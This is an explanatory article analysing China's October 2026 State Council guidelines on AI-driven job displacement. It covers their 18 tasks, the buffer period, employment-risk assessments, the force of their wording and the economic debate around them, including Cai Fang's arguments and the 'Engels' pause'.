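# China's October 2026 guidelines on AI and employment compared with other countries' responses to AI job displacement

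## How AI displaces workers and what governments can do about it

On 23 October 2026 the General Office of the State Council, the secretariat of China's cabinet, published guidelines on artificial intelligence (AI) and employment. They set 18 tasks for ministries and provincial governments. Many of these concern using AI to create jobs through start-ups, training and new occupations. Others concern displacement, in which people lose jobs or job openings because AI does the work. By the end of 2025, more than 30 per cent of Chinese manufacturers with annual revenue of at least 20 million yuan (about 3 million US dollars) had already adopted AI, according to *China issues guidelines to promote employment amid AI advances* (2026), an English-language account by the state news agency Xinhua.

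Other governments have responded differently. The United States favours rapid adoption, with training for people who need new work. Employers in the European Union must inform and consult workers' representatives before large job cuts, and in some member states they also negotiate compensation. South Korea, Singapore, Japan, Britain and India use other combinations of policies. Much of the disagreement is factual: how many jobs AI has displaced so far, whether a government can steer how companies adopt it, and whether notice and retraining do much for displaced workers.

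### Four ways AI reduces work for people

An employer can need fewer people, or pay them less, without dismissing anyone. In the mildest case, AI takes over some tasks, such as drafting letters or summarising calls, and the employee keeps the job and spends the time on other work. Researchers often measure an occupation's AI exposure, which is the share of its tasks that AI could do or speed up, whether or not anyone uses it that way. A highly exposed job may therefore survive with a different mix of tasks.

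AI's effect on a job depends heavily on which tasks it takes over. PwC's *2026全球人工智能就业晴雨表* (2026), the mainland China edition of the consultancy's annual report on AI and jobs, draws on more than a billion job adverts from six continents. According to the report, AI does the basic work in 22 per cent of advertised jobs and leaves the specialised part to people. In 52 per cent, AI does the complex work, so the job requires less expertise than before.

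Employers can also freeze hiring. As people retire or resign, AI takes over their work, and the payroll shrinks over a year or two with no announcement. This hurts applicants, most of them young, who never learn that a job would have been open. A Chinese commentator, 邱, in *人工智能越来越强,咱们的“饭碗”还端得稳吗?*, expected AI to take over some standardised and entry-level posts and reduce opportunities for such work, but argued that earlier waves of technology had not caused mass unemployment. The junior posts that remain may be harder to get. PwC found that employers ask for skills such as leadership and strategic thinking seven times as often in the entry-level jobs that AI affects most as in the jobs it affects least. China's education ministry expected a record 12.7 million new graduates in 2026, according to *Aktionsplan zur Stabilisierung der Beschäftigung vorgestellt* (2026), a German-language report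 on the state-run site China.org.cn, so a freeze on entry-level hiring affects a very large group.

Job cuts are the form of displacement that makes the news. An employer decides that AI can do the work and ends the contracts of the people who did it. When an employer dismisses many workers at once for reasons unrelated to their conduct, the legal term is "collective redundancy" in Europe and "mass layoff" in the United States.

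Finally, an employer may keep the worker but lower their pay or grade. If AI now handles the difficult part of a job, the employer can argue that the remaining work deserves a junior's wage. Job adverts are a poor guide to how often this happens, because they record the skills employers want rather than how they treat existing staff. In the PwC analysis, the companies with the largest productivity gains had raised pay and hired more people. This is a correlation, and thriving companies tend to do both anyway, but it counts against assuming that AI generally pushes wages down.

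Of these changes, only hiring freezes and job cuts count as displacement as defined here. A worker whose pay is cut still has a job, although one who drops two grades may see little difference.

Dismissal rules cover only some of the ways AI displaces workers. They typically require an employer who wants to end a contract to have a valid reason, give notice, pay severance, or do some combination of these. They apply when an employer cuts existing jobs, but not when it freezes a vacancy, because the person who would have filled it has no contract and usually does not know there is anything to complain about. Changing a worker's tasks does not normally trigger them either, because the contract continues.

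Pay cuts are harder to address than dismissals. Contract law often limits an employer's power to cut pay without the worker's agreement, but dismissal rules apply only if the worker refuses and the employer then ends the job. A worker who resigns over the cut may have to prove that the employer left no real choice.

Making dismissals more expensive also makes hiring freezes more attractive, because an employer that can wait for people to leave saves the severance pay. Strict rules may therefore protect people who have jobs partly at the expense of those looking for one. The size of this effect depends on staff turnover. A call centre that loses a third of its staff every year can shrink quickly without dismissing anybody, while a steelworks, where fewer people leave, cannot.

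### A customer-service centre with 300 employees

An invented case makes it easier to compare what different countries require. A customer-service centre with 300 employees moves 120 jobs to AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks, such as changing a booking and refunding the difference, without a person directing each step. The employees in those jobs have worked there for an average of five years.

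Customer service is a realistic choice of trade. Gong Piming, a researcher at a think tank under China's main economic planning agency, listed customer-service representatives among the first occupations that AI affects, along with assembly-line workers, software engineers, clerical assistants and junior accountants. Gong's article appeared in the newspaper Study Times in November 2025, and Geopolitechs, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, translated it.

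Legal duties often depend on how many people an employer dismisses, what share of the workforce they make up (here two-fifths) and how long they have worked there. The company might dismiss the 120 people, retrain them for other posts or offer them worse-paid ones, and the example deliberately leaves this open.

### When policies act and how strongly they bind

Governments can act before a company deploys AI, when it dismisses workers, or after they have lost their jobs. Only early action can influence a hiring freeze directly, since a freeze involves no dismissals to regulate. Acting early also requires the most foresight, because officials reviewing a project must estimate job losses that may not happen or may happen at a competitor. Their intervention can save jobs, but a wrong estimate can hold back a useful system.

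Rules that apply at dismissal involve less guesswork than earlier measures, because the employer knows who will go and when. But by then the employer has usually paid for the AI system and planned around it, so the rules mostly affect when dismissals happen and how much they cost. Help after job loss goes to people who clearly need it, but it can miss those whom AI kept from getting a job in the first place. For instance, unemployment insurance normally covers only people who have contributed to it, which excludes graduates who never found a first job.

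Policies differ in force as well as timing. Binding law places a duty on employers or the state that courts or inspectors can enforce. An administrative instruction binds officials, who answer to their superiors for carrying it out. Encouragement leaves the decision to the company, sometimes with a financial incentive. The table gives an example of each combination of timing and force. The first two entries under binding law are general types, and the other examples come from the guidelines. The full Chinese text of the guidelines is in *国务院办公厅发文：减缓人工智能应用就业替代影响* (2026), on the Phoenix news portal (凤凰网).

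| | Binding law | Administrative instruction | Encouragement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before deployment | Duty to consult employees' representatives about new technology | Employment-risk assessment | Guidance towards work that people and machines share |
| At dismissal | Minimum notice and severance pay | Joint official response to labour-relations risks linked to AI | Unemployment buffer period |
| After job loss | Unemployment insurance benefits | Career guidance, training and job referrals | Invitations to unemployed people to join AI courses |

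Two of these terms come from China. An employment-risk assessment is an official estimate of the jobs an AI project may create and destroy, made while the project is under review. An unemployment buffer period is the time before jobs end when a company warns affected workers and helps them move to other work. The guidelines do not specify its length.

A measure that is mandatory in one country may only be encouraged in another, so a list of measures alone would make the Chinese and European approaches look more alike than they are. Advance notice means telling workers, and sometimes the authorities, about job cuts before they happen. American and European law requires it for many large cuts. China's October guidelines only encourage companies to give it when they deploy AI on a large scale. Yicai Global's *China Issues Guidelines to Mitigate AI's Impact on Jobs* uses the word "encouraged",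 which matches the Chinese verb.

Legally binding measures do not always have a strong effect. A statutory duty with a small fine may influence a company less than a loan it badly wants. An instruction to officials may also matter a great deal to a company that needs their approval for its next project, which is an important channel of influence in China.

### From the "AI+" opinions to the October guidelines

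In August 2025, fourteen months before the guidelines, the State Council issued its "AI+" opinions, *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* (2025), which promote AI across the whole economy and include a short passage on jobs. On 27 January 2026 the labour ministry promised a document on AI's effect on the job market, according to *New policies seek to boost employment* (Li, 2026), and the October guidelines are probably that document. In May a State Council leading group published its *Action Plan for Stabilizing, Expanding and Improving the Quality of Jobs* (2026), which combined new AI occupations with retraining for workers in traditional industries. A five-year plan for the employment-first strategy, China's policy of weighing effects on jobs in all major economic decisions, followed in June. It ordered research into a system for monitoring AI's effect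 on employment, according to The Next Web's *China's new five-year plan makes tracking AI's hit to jobs a national priority*.

### What a State Council opinion is

The guidelines are an "opinion" (*yijian*), a type of official document that is less optional than the English word suggests. China's rules on official documents, in force since July 2012, list fifteen types (the Chinese text is in *Regulations Regarding Official Document Management Work by Party and Government Institutions*, from the US Congressional-Executive Commission on China). Officials use an order to promulgate regulations or announce major compulsory measures, and an opinion to set out views on an important question and ways of handling it. An opinion is neither a statute, which the national legislature passes, nor a regulation.

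Within the state, the guidelines work as an instruction. The General Office addressed them, as document number 29 of its 2026 series, dated 16 October, to every provincial-level government and to the ministries and agencies under the State Council. It said it was writing with the State Council's consent. This matters because, under the 2012 rules, a government's general office may write to lower governments on that government's authority. An ordinary ministry may not issue directives to them, so the labour ministry could not have instructed the provinces in this way on its own.

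In the closing part of the guidelines, the General Office tells regions and departments to carry out the tasks according to local conditions, puts the labour authorities and the development and reform authorities in charge of coordination, and requires major matters to be reported to the Party leadership and the State Council. This part sets no deadline or penalty.

The General Office addressed the guidelines to officials, and they only encourage advance notice. This implies, though the guidelines do not say so, that an employee who received no warning could not sue the employer for breaking them and would have to base any claim on China's existing labour law. The guidelines may still affect companies indirectly, because the officials who received them review AI projects and help decide which employers qualify for special loans to keep or add staff.

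The local response to the "AI+" opinions suggests how provinces and cities might carry out such a document. Geopolitechs, a newsletter, reported that Hunan province issued its implementation plan in October 2025 and included employment-risk assessment in it. The State Council's wording on this point was ambiguous. In the English translation from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, the State Council wanted more use of AI in assessing employment risks, while Geopolitechs took it to mean assessing the risks that AI creates for employment. The October guidelines confirm Geopolitechs's reading. Shanghai's labour bureau cited the opinions in *关于开展 2026 年度人工智能推介官培训认证工作的通知* (2026), which announced a 40-hour course and certificate for "AI promoters". Some of the district courses are open to registered unemployed people, among others.

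Local governments may also push AI adoption further than Beijing asked. The "AI+" opinions set a national target of more than 70 per cent for the spread of new smart devices and AI agents by 2027. Chongqing's city government set targets of more than 70 per cent in 2026 and more than 80 per cent in 2027 in its December 2025 action plan, *重庆市推动“人工智能+”行动方案*. The October guidelines set no such target for displacement. The closest is the June plan's ceiling of 5.5 per cent on average urban unemployment, reported by Caixin Global, but that rate does not separate jobs lost to AI from jobs lost to a property slump. Local officials who want to show results therefore have a numerical target for adoption but only general instructions on displacement by AI.

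## What China's guidelines ask of officials and employers

Six of the 18 tasks deal directly with displacement (6, 7, 12, 16, 17 and 18), and task 13 covers rights at work. The table follows the order of the full Chinese text on 凤凰网 (ifeng.com).

| Area | Tasks | Main content |
|---|---|---|
| Job creation | 1–4 | Core AI industries in eastern China and related work such as data labelling inland; loans, start-up support and cheap digital tools for smaller companies; new occupations such as AI trainer |
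| Job-friendly upgrading | 5–7 | Work that people and machines share; slower displacement; employment-risk assessment |
| Skills | 8–9 | New university programmes; a special AI training plan |
| Employment services | 10–12 | AI that matches people with vacancies and benefits; help for displaced workers |
| Rights and social security | 13–15 | Action against abusive algorithms; pensions and injury cover for gig workers; pay systems that reward knowledge and skill |
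| Monitoring and response | 16–18 | Shared data, surveys and research centres; plans for large-scale unemployment |

### Where AI should go first and where it should go slowly

Under task 6, officials should promote AI first in jobs that are dangerous or that employers struggle to fill. In labour-intensive industries, they should be cautious about the scope, intensity and pace of AI adoption and minimise the shock to workers.

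The guidelines do not list the labour-intensive industries or give officials a tool for slowing a company down, such as a quota or a permit. They contain nothing like the minimum share of human work that Jiangsu province proposed to explore in September, according to *国务院部署应对AI替岗，劳动者转型能获得什么政策支持？* (2026), an analysis in the daily newspaper Beijing News (新京报).

The two halves of this instruction can conflict. Lou Lingtong, the general manager of a robotics company in Zhejiang, described garment makers that constantly need to replace workers who retire or leave. Officials should go slowly in garment factories because they are labour-intensive, but should also prioritise them because they are short of workers.

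The Chinese wording partly reconciles the priority given to automation with the caution about it, because the priority applies to particular posts and the caution to whole industries. An official could favour machines for the posts a factory cannot fill and still discourage it from automating the rest. But that reading would help an employer that wants to cut its workforce through a hiring freeze, since each post it leaves vacant can look like a labour shortage.

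### The unemployment buffer period

Advance notice appears only in the last sentence of task 6, where the General Office encourages companies to explore a buffer-period system, to tell affected workers in advance while rolling out AI on a large scale, and to help them move to other jobs. The verb *guli* ("encourage") applies to the whole sentence, including the part about notice, and "explore" weakens the wording further. A company could study the idea, decide against it and still have done roughly what the General Office encouraged.

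Some English-language coverage made the request to companies sound like a duty. Zhang and Fan's Caixin Global article, *China Issues 18-Point Plan to Protect Workers From AI Job Losses* (2026), correctly said that the plan urged companies to give notice, but the AI-generated digest on the same web page said the State Council was "requiring" notice and support. EconoTimes' *China Tells Firms to Pair AI Adoption With Support for Affected Workers* (2026) uses "tells" in its headline but "asking" in its text. Its subheading also places the notice before large-scale deployment, whereas the Chinese phrase means "in the course of" deployment. Xinhua's official English summary omits the buffer period, so readers who don't know Chinese had to rely on versions like these.

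Any duty to give notice still comes from existing labour law. A month after the guidelines came out, *减缓AI替代冲击 释放就业发展新动能* (2026), a commentary in the China Youth Daily, still described the buffer period as something companies are encouraged to explore.

The guidelines give little detail to an employer willing to offer a buffer period. The General Office did not set its length or, as 新京报 pointed out, the rate of pay during it. It also did not define "large scale" or "affected", or say whether employers should give notice of the new system or of the date jobs end. The customer-service centre with 120 jobs at stake could warn its staff six months or one week ahead and call either a buffer period. Employees who kept working would presumably receive their normal wages, because their contracts would still be in force. It is less clear what the company would have to pay someone it released for full-time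 training.

Some workers already negotiate such a period for themselves. The newspaper described Ms Guo in Guangdong, a graduate in Japanese who translated and checked subtitles for a company selling short dramas abroad. At first AI translated the subtitles and Guo corrected them. Then the company gave the whole job to AI to save money, and Guo bargained for one month to look for other work while still employed.

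Guo got time but no new post, whereas Yuchen, a customer-service worker at the online retailer JD.com, became an AI trainer at the same company. After almost ten years of answering customers, Yuchen could spot the faults in the AI's replies. JD.com said that it had moved thousands of customer-service staff into upgraded roles over about two years. The figure is the company's own and does not show how many others left. The two cases show why the General Office paired notice with help in changing jobs, since a month's warning is much more useful to someone who has a job to move into.

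### The employment-risk assessment

Task 7 is firmer, but it binds officials rather than companies. When an AI project in a "market access" field may seriously affect employment, officials should assess that risk while reviewing the project. Relevant departments must then coordinate help for workers who need to change jobs. For AI projects in all other fields, officials should carry out assessments "in light of actual conditions", so a province can do many or very few.

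The guidelines do not define "market access". In Chinese economic regulation, the term usually concerns who may enter a line of business. The main instrument is the negative list for market access, a national list of activities that are closed to investors or open only with a permit. Ding, Ning and Wu (2025) treat that list as the country's system of market-access regulation in *市场准入管制对就业的影响*, a study of employment at listed Chinese companies. If task 7 uses the term in this sense, the stricter rule covers fields in which companies already need official permission, and the assessment is added to an existing review. I infer this from how the term is used elsewhere, but it fits the instruction to assess "at the same time".

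On that reading, the looser rule would probably apply to the customer-service centre. Officials might not assess it at all, because a company that simply subscribes to AI agents may have no project for them to review.

The stricter rule is also partly circular, because officials must decide whether a project may seriously affect jobs before they assess how serious the effect may be. A threshold for that first decision, such as 100 jobs or a tenth of the workforce, would have solved this, but the rule doesn't set one.

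Zhang and Fan described officials assessing job risks before approving high-impact projects. That order is plausible, but task 7 does not make approval depend on the result. The only consequence it specifies for a high-impact project is support for the workers. 新京报 likewise warned against reading the task as a new approval procedure for every AI project.

In *人工智能就业风险审查*, a commentary for Internet Law Review, Zhang Ying (2026) argued that detailed rules could later turn the assessment into a real hurdle because it forms part of project review. For now, Zhang classed it with the provisions that only encourage or guide. That is right for companies, which acquire no new legal duty, but it understates the obligation on officials, whom the General Office has instructed to carry out the assessments.

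This procedure predates the guidelines. In 2024 the central authorities called for assessments of job creation and unemployment risk alongside major policies, major projects and decisions on where to locate industry. Tiantai county in Zhejiang had assessed 13 major projects by the end of November 2025. In July 2026 the labour ministry and three other national bodies called for faster work on a system for assessing AI's effect on employment, as 每日经济新闻 (2026) reported in *人社部：加快建立人工智能就业影响评估体系*. They also wanted to steer resources for innovation towards uses that could create many jobs, an aim that task 7 of the guidelines repeats almost word for word. The October guidelines add that the assessment should take place when an AI project is reviewed.

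Task 7 does not prescribe an assessment method. In 中国青年报, Shen Wei, an associate professor at Central China Normal University, proposed that decisions on adopting AI should take account of the jobs affected, the workers' skills and how hard it would be to place them elsewhere. Shen also wanted officials to adjust training during the rollout and follow up on the workers afterwards. The guidelines provide for an assessment only at the review stage, when the estimate is least reliable.

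Zhang Ying warned that officials will miss gradual staff reductions if they rely on what companies volunteer. In Zhang's example, three people using AI can do the work of ten. The job still exists, but seven people are surplus. An employer has little reason to forecast redundancies in a document that officials will read while deciding on its project.

### Training and help after a job ends

Tasks 8 and 9 concern skills. Task 8 encourages universities and vocational schools to adjust their programmes faster, add AI subjects more quickly than usual and offer short "micro-majors". Leading technology companies can help design courses and train teachers. These measures are aimed at people who have not yet started work and will do little for mid-career clerks.

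Task 9 covers a special AI training plan within "Skills Light the Way Ahead" (技能照亮前程), the national programme of subsidised vocational training. Local governments must match their digital courses to market demand and should encourage graduates, migrant workers and unemployed people to take courses that lead to AI jobs or start-ups. Free online courses are meant for everyone else.

The guidelines set no number of training places. On 10 October, Li Zhong, a vice-minister of labour, had given a target of 50 million subsidised places in all subjects between 2026 and 2030, according to a state-television report on 凤凰网. That averages 10 million a year, but the programme had already provided more than 11 million in 2025, as 环球网 (2026) reported in *聚焦稳就业保权益*. Officials could meet the target while training slightly fewer people each year than in 2025. One of the five training drives planned for 2026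 was on AI skills, so AI's share may still grow.

AI courses may also not be what displaced workers need most. Shen argued for helping them into occupations close to their old ones, where they can still use their experience, rather than pushing everyone towards algorithm research. Yuchen's move at JD.com was into a related occupation like this.

Task 12 deals with people whom AI has already displaced. Officials should offer eligible people targeted career guidance, training, job referrals and help starting a business. They should also pay unemployment insurance promptly and in full to those who have contributed. Both instructions include the phrase "according to regulations", so existing conditions apply. Workers qualify for unemployment insurance if they and their employer have contributed for at least a year, they lost the job involuntarily, and they are registered as unemployed and looking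 for work. Most of the 120 people at the customer-service centre would meet the contribution requirement, since their average service is five years.

Proving that AI caused a job loss could be harder. The General Office offers targeted help to workers "affected" by AI displacement but gives employment offices no test for deciding who they are. An employer may well describe AI-related job cuts as a reorganisation.

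The guidelines contain no new cash benefit. In *有效减缓人工智能应用就业替代影响* (2026), a commentary in China Education Daily (中国教育报), a Renmin University professor proposed exploring income support for workers moving between jobs, along with protection for flexible workers. Yicai Global reported that Liu Enzhi, an associate professor at Tsinghua University, also called for stable income during the transition. Unemployment insurance remains the main cash support in the guidelines, and the labour ministry aims to expand its coverage only slightly, from about 251 million people at the end of September 2026 to 255 million in 2030.

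### Algorithms and rights at work

Task 13 comes closest to imposing requirements on employers, because it rests on laws that already bind them. Under it, officials should press companies to meet their legal duties on pay, rest, leave and workplace safety as people and machines divide work in new ways. They should also regulate the use of AI in personnel management and act against discrimination, fake job adverts and breaches of privacy or rest time caused by the misuse of algorithms. A company cannot defend the unlawful rejection of applicants by saying that software made the decision.

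The General Office asked for research into the basic rights of people who work alongside AI and for better ways of negotiating over workers' interests. It did not give employees a right to be consulted before their employer introduces an AI system.

Displacement can also push people into gig work, where they have less protection. Under task 14, officials should encourage gig workers to join the urban employees' pension scheme and expand trials of work-injury insurance. A customer-service worker who became a courier might gain injury cover this way, although 新京报 cautioned that such trials do not give gig workers all the insurance that employees get.

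Task 15, on pay, includes little to protect workers whose grade falls because AI has made their jobs simpler and cheaper. Most of its specific measures are for people with scarce skills: pay systems suited to AI staff, salaries for senior specialists that reflect their knowledge, and reference rates for skilled workers' minimum pay.

### Monitoring and plans for large-scale unemployment

The last three tasks are for officials and researchers. Under task 16, departments should share data on AI industries and employment and build joint models to give early warning of trouble in a region or an industry. Task 17 adds a special survey of AI's effect on jobs and a group of research centres at existing universities and institutes. It also adds continuous tracking of how far AI has spread, the jobs it creates and replaces, and the skills employers want.

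Task 17 could reveal hiring freezes, which the buffer period and task 12 largely miss. Bao Chunlei, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Labour and Social Security, told The Beijing News (新京报) that companies may respond to AI by freezing hiring. Task 17 is broad enough to include vacancies, but it has no timetable, and officials do not have to publish what they find.

Task 18 adds AI to the risks covered by the existing system for preventing large-scale unemployment. Officials should draw up contingency plans and respond jointly to labour disputes and other tensions connected with AI. This task may matter more than its mild wording suggests, because the June five-year plan for the employment-first strategy treats avoiding large-scale unemployment as a minimum requirement. A local leader risks little by ignoring the buffer period, but failing to foresee the closure of several large call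 centres in the same month is a more serious problem. However, the guidelines set no number of job losses that would trigger a contingency plan.

### How strongly the wording binds

Chinese laws usually express duties with *yingdang* ("shall"), *bixu* ("must") or *bude* ("must not"). The guidelines use none of these words. Their strongest term is *yao* (要), which in policy documents means something between "must" and "should". The General Office used *yao* as an instruction four times, always to government bodies. It used the term *guli* ("encourage") eleven times, for companies, universities, local governments and workers.

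| Wording | Who should act | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| *Yao* ("must" or "should") | Government departments and local governments | Coordinating job-change support for high-impact projects; matching training to demand; carrying out the guidelines |
| Plain instruction, such as "carry out" or "include" | Officials, usually by implication | Assessing high-impact projects in market-access fields; the special survey; contingency plans |
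| Instruction with a qualification, such as "as far as possible" | Officials, with wide discretion | Limiting the shock in labour-intensive industries; assessing other projects; helping eligible displaced workers |
| *Duncu* ("press") | Officials, who press companies | Existing legal duties on pay, rest and safety |
| *Yindao* ("guide") | Officials, who influence companies | Work that people and machines share; pay systems for AI staff |
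| *Guli* ("encourage") | Companies, if they choose | The buffer period, with advance notice and help in changing jobs |

An English translation can easily obscure whether an instruction is for officials or companies, because Chinese policy documents often omit the subject of a sentence. For example, "carry out an employment-risk assessment" is an instruction to the officials reviewing a project, since the assessment takes place during their review, but it can look like an order to the company that owns the project.

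### Missing money and penalties

The guidelines don't set a threshold for assessments, a list of industries, a notice period or a rule on pay during the buffer. They also lack a penalty and a dedicated budget for displaced workers. They have no penalty because they were issued as an opinion, which cannot create an offence. Leaving out the budget was more of a choice. The General Office named specific sources of finance for job creation, including a national venture-capital fund, a national AI investment fund and a special loan programme for employers that keep or add staff, but the only source it named for displaced workers was unemployment insurance, which already existed.

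A company that offers a buffer period will therefore probably bear most of the cost, which competitors can avoid by not offering one. Large, profitable employers are the most likely to volunteer, but even they may have too few jobs to offer. Zhang Ying cited JD.com's plan, announced in June 2026, to retrain 700,000 front-line workers, many of them to maintain and repair robots. Robot maintenance may provide only about 10,000 jobs, or one for every 70 of those workers. Zhang added that most companies have less cash than JD.com, so public money would have to cover part of the cost of moving people into new work.

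### National measures since October

The National Development and Reform Commission, China's main economic planning agency, outlined its next steps on 3 November. *密切关注人工智能对就业影响，发改委明确应对举措* (Zhu, 2026), an article for the business news outlet Yicai, reports that the deputy department head Wang Ruomeng promised closer monitoring of displacement and a social security system better suited to changing forms of work. Wang wanted model trainers and data labellers added to the official classification of occupations. The commission would also prioritise AI projects in mining, work at heights and disaster relief, which matches the preference for dangerous jobs in task 6.

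Wang also announced a guide that will classify the situations in which organisations use AI. Task 7 applies to "application scenario projects", so the guide could help officials decide which projects to assess. But Wang did not link the guide to employment, and it may serve only to promote AI.

Zhang Ying expected the labour ministry, the planning agency and local governments to issue detailed rules within one or two years and to make employment assessments a routine part of compliance. To prepare, Zhang advised companies to include a statement of the effect on jobs with each new AI project and to keep evidence of any retraining they provide. These records could matter in later labour disputes, even though the guidelines do not require employers to keep them.

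## Why Beijing wants to steer the adoption of AI

The guidelines rest on the view that a government should influence how companies use AI as well as help people who have lost their jobs. The fullest case for this comes from Cai Fang, a labour economist and former vice-president of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, a state research institution.

### Cai Fang's argument

*Harnessing Artificial Intelligence to Create More and Better Jobs* (Cai, 2025) begins with a distinction that the economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo draw between using AI to extend what workers can do and using it to take over their work. Either use may raise productivity, so a company that wants higher productivity need not choose the second.

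Cai argued that AI, if left alone, may destroy more jobs than it creates, and that the new jobs may come later. In a July 2024 article, *How to View the Impact of AI on Employment?*, Cai had also written that new jobs usually go to different people, who may even belong to a different generation. Total employment can therefore recover without helping the people who lost their jobs. A 50-year-old clerk, for example, gains little from a job that a 25-year-old fills ten years later.

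In standard theory, companies look for technology that saves whatever is scarce and expensive. In China, that was increasingly labour. The population aged 15 to 64 peaked in 2013, and average real wages rose by 128 per cent between 2006 and 2021, against 57 per cent worldwide. Chinese factories installed 276,000 industrial robots in 2023, 51 per cent of the world total. Cai feared that companies would, out of inertia, go on replacing people with AI even after the labour shortage had eased. Replacement would then be a choice rather than a necessity, and policy could change it.

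Cai then pointed out that a company can raise labour productivity, or output per unit of labour, either by cutting staff or by producing and selling more, for instance through better products or a smoother supply chain. Cai also wanted innovators to pursue aims other than productivity, many of which create work, such as better care for older people.

The arithmetic is right, but it helps workers only if there is enough demand. Suppose AI lets 180 people at the customer-service centre do the work of 300. The company can use all 300 only if it finds two-thirds more work for them, and customers are unlikely to call that much more often because the answers have improved. Cai accepted that the whole economy faces a similar problem, since higher productivity has to raise incomes and higher incomes have to raise spending. Cai did not expect either to happen by itself.

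Cai argued in June 2026 that companies also have the wrong incentives, writing on the front page of Study Times, the newspaper of the Central Party School, which trains senior officials. Replacing workers "can produce immediate market returns", as translated in Pekingnology's *Cai Fang's prescription for AI job disruption in China*, whereas the benefits of creating jobs often go to society and take longer to arrive. Cai therefore wanted the state to give people who develop job-creating technology some of those benefits in advance, and to use laws, industrial policy and penalties to promote such technology.

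Cai also thought the government should not be neutral between employers and workers, because workers start from the weaker position. Cai's 2025 paper drew on the American philosopher John Rawls, who held that people who did not know their own place in society would choose rules that protect the worst off. The October guidelines are milder than the rules Cai proposed, which included human review of any decision on mass dismissals and a requirement that companies as well as the government retrain workers.

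### Speed, needless replacement and the "Engels' pause"

Zhang Jie, an economist at Renmin University, was more concerned with the speed of the change. Zhang told Beijing Daily after the guidelines came out that the internet mainly connected people, whereas AI's main strength is replacing labour. If the change is gradual, Zhang said, workers can move to other industries or learn new skills, and the risk stays manageable.

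The speed of adoption determines how many workers the customer-service centre has to dismiss. If 30 people leave every year, the company can move 120 jobs to AI over four years without dismissing anyone. If it does so in one year, it has to dismiss about 90. But the slower transition still removes 120 openings for applicants, and unless new jobs eventually appear, it only postpones the loss.

Wei Qijia, a researcher at the State Information Center, which belongs to China's planning agency, suggested sorting new uses of AI and restraining unnecessary replacement of workers that brings no gain in social welfare. Wei made the proposal at a seminar on 22 October 2026, according to its host, the media studio 三里河 (Sanlihe). If an AI system does for 95 yuan what a worker does for 100, the company saves 5 yuan, but the worker may lose the whole 100 until they find another job. The replacement would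 be easier to justify if the system also prevented accidents.

This distinction is sensible but would be hard for officials to apply. The company might pass the 5 yuan on to customers through lower prices, and a mediocre system may become much better within a year. Officials would have to decide how much benefit is enough, often before the company knows what the system can do.

The seminar's theme was the "Engels' pause", a period in which output grows while wages stagnate. The economic historian Robert Allen named it after Friedrich Engels, who described the poverty of English workers in 1845. Allen applied the term to Britain between 1780 and 1840, when output per worker rose by 46 per cent and real wages by only 12 per cent. Miao Yijing, a Marxism scholar at South China Agricultural University, cited these figures in November.

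Wang Song, who teaches economics at the Central Party School, told the seminar that such a pause is temporary and is caused by how people organise production around a technology. According to Wang, rich countries escaped it through collective wage bargaining, new kinds of work and value extracted from poorer countries in unequal trade. Digital technology is now changing all these conditions, so Wang called for formal ways of sharing the gains. Qi Hao, an economist at Renmin University, blamed capitalism more directly and considered the United States at risk because labour's share of income there had fallen by 5 percentage points since 2000, to 51.6 per cent in 2025.

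This reading of history suits the Party. If capitalism causes the pause, a socialist state can claim that it can prevent it without giving up the technology. But collective bargaining, Wang's first remedy, is weak in China, where the Party leads the only legal trade union federation. And because Allen's figures measure output and pay per worker, a pause can occur while everyone has a job, so officials could meet every employment target while wages stay flat.

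Su Jian, an economist at Peking University, was less worried than some others at the seminar. Su argued that sewing machines and computers had made products cheaper, which created new demand and new industries. Su recommended retraining workers and making it less costly for small companies to experiment.

### Unemployment, unrest and the cost of welfare

Beijing also has political reasons to prevent job losses. *The Political Limits of China's AI Diffusion Ambitions* (Scanlon, 2026) describes a tacit bargain in which citizens accept one-party rule in return for rising living standards. Visible job losses threaten that bargain, and the government fears the strikes, protests and online campaigns that may follow.

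Young people are the most obvious concern. Unemployment among 16- to 24-year-olds not in school reached 18.9 per cent in August 2025 and was still 16.9 per cent in March 2026. An older measure reached 21.3 per cent in mid-2023, before the statistics bureau suspended publication for several months and changed its method, according to Stephen G., in *China on AI Job Loss*. These figures do not show that AI is to blame, since private companies were hiring little and the property market was in crisis. But this year's record number of graduates entered a job market that could absorb few further losses.

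A dispute over driverless taxis in the city of Wuhan seems to have changed official thinking. In June 2024, after the internet company Baidu had introduced the vehicles there, a local taxi firm published a letter accusing technology companies of taking drivers' livelihoods. Public anger grew when one of the vehicles hit a pedestrian. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, wrote in *China is getting worried about AI & jobs* that several influential people in Chinese AI policy had independently called the dispute a turning point. He had also heard that drivers blocked the service by ordering cars and cancelling at the last minute, but found no record of it. According to Scanlon, the authorities stopped approving more Baidu vehicles for several months.

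Sheehan's small surveys also suggest growing concern about jobs. Sheehan asked roughly a dozen Chinese specialists who inform government regulation and company policy to rank AI risks by how much they worried about each over the coming decade. They ranked AI's impact on jobs sixth out of seven in early 2024 and second, almost level with misinformation, in early 2026.

Sheehan called these surveys "very unscientific". A dozen people are too few to represent Chinese policymakers, the selection was not random, and participants may not have said what they really thought. A ranking also shows only the order of their worries, so jobs could have risen in the ranking partly because another risk came to seem less pressing. But official documents also came to show more concern about jobs. The first version of China's AI safety framework, from 2024, described the effects on employment vaguely and mildly.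 The second, from September 2025, warned of a significant decline in demand for traditional labour.

The leadership is much less willing to expand welfare. In 2021 Xi Jinping warned against the "idleness-breeding trap of welfarism" and criticised Latin American countries for supporting people who did not work. Money is also a problem. Between 2016 and 2020 the central government committed 100 billion yuan to help an estimated 1.3 million displaced coal workers, or about 77,000 yuan each, and expected local governments to add similar sums. Many local governments are now heavily in debt, and Stephen G. doubted that they could afford comparable support for people who lose their jobs to AI. Persuading companies to keep or move their staff costs the state far less.

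Some members of China's legislative and advisory bodies wanted companies to bear more of the cost of AI job losses. At the 2025 annual meetings, Liu Qingfeng, the head of the AI company iFlytek, proposed special insurance against AI unemployment and a grace period of 6 to 12 months for layoffs. Lü Guoquan, a senior official of the trade union federation, suggested that China could follow other countries by limiting how many workers in one position a company may replace, or by requiring it to spend part of its savings from automation on training. The October guidelines include a buffer period, but not the minimum length Liu proposed, and they do not require companies to spend automation savings on training.

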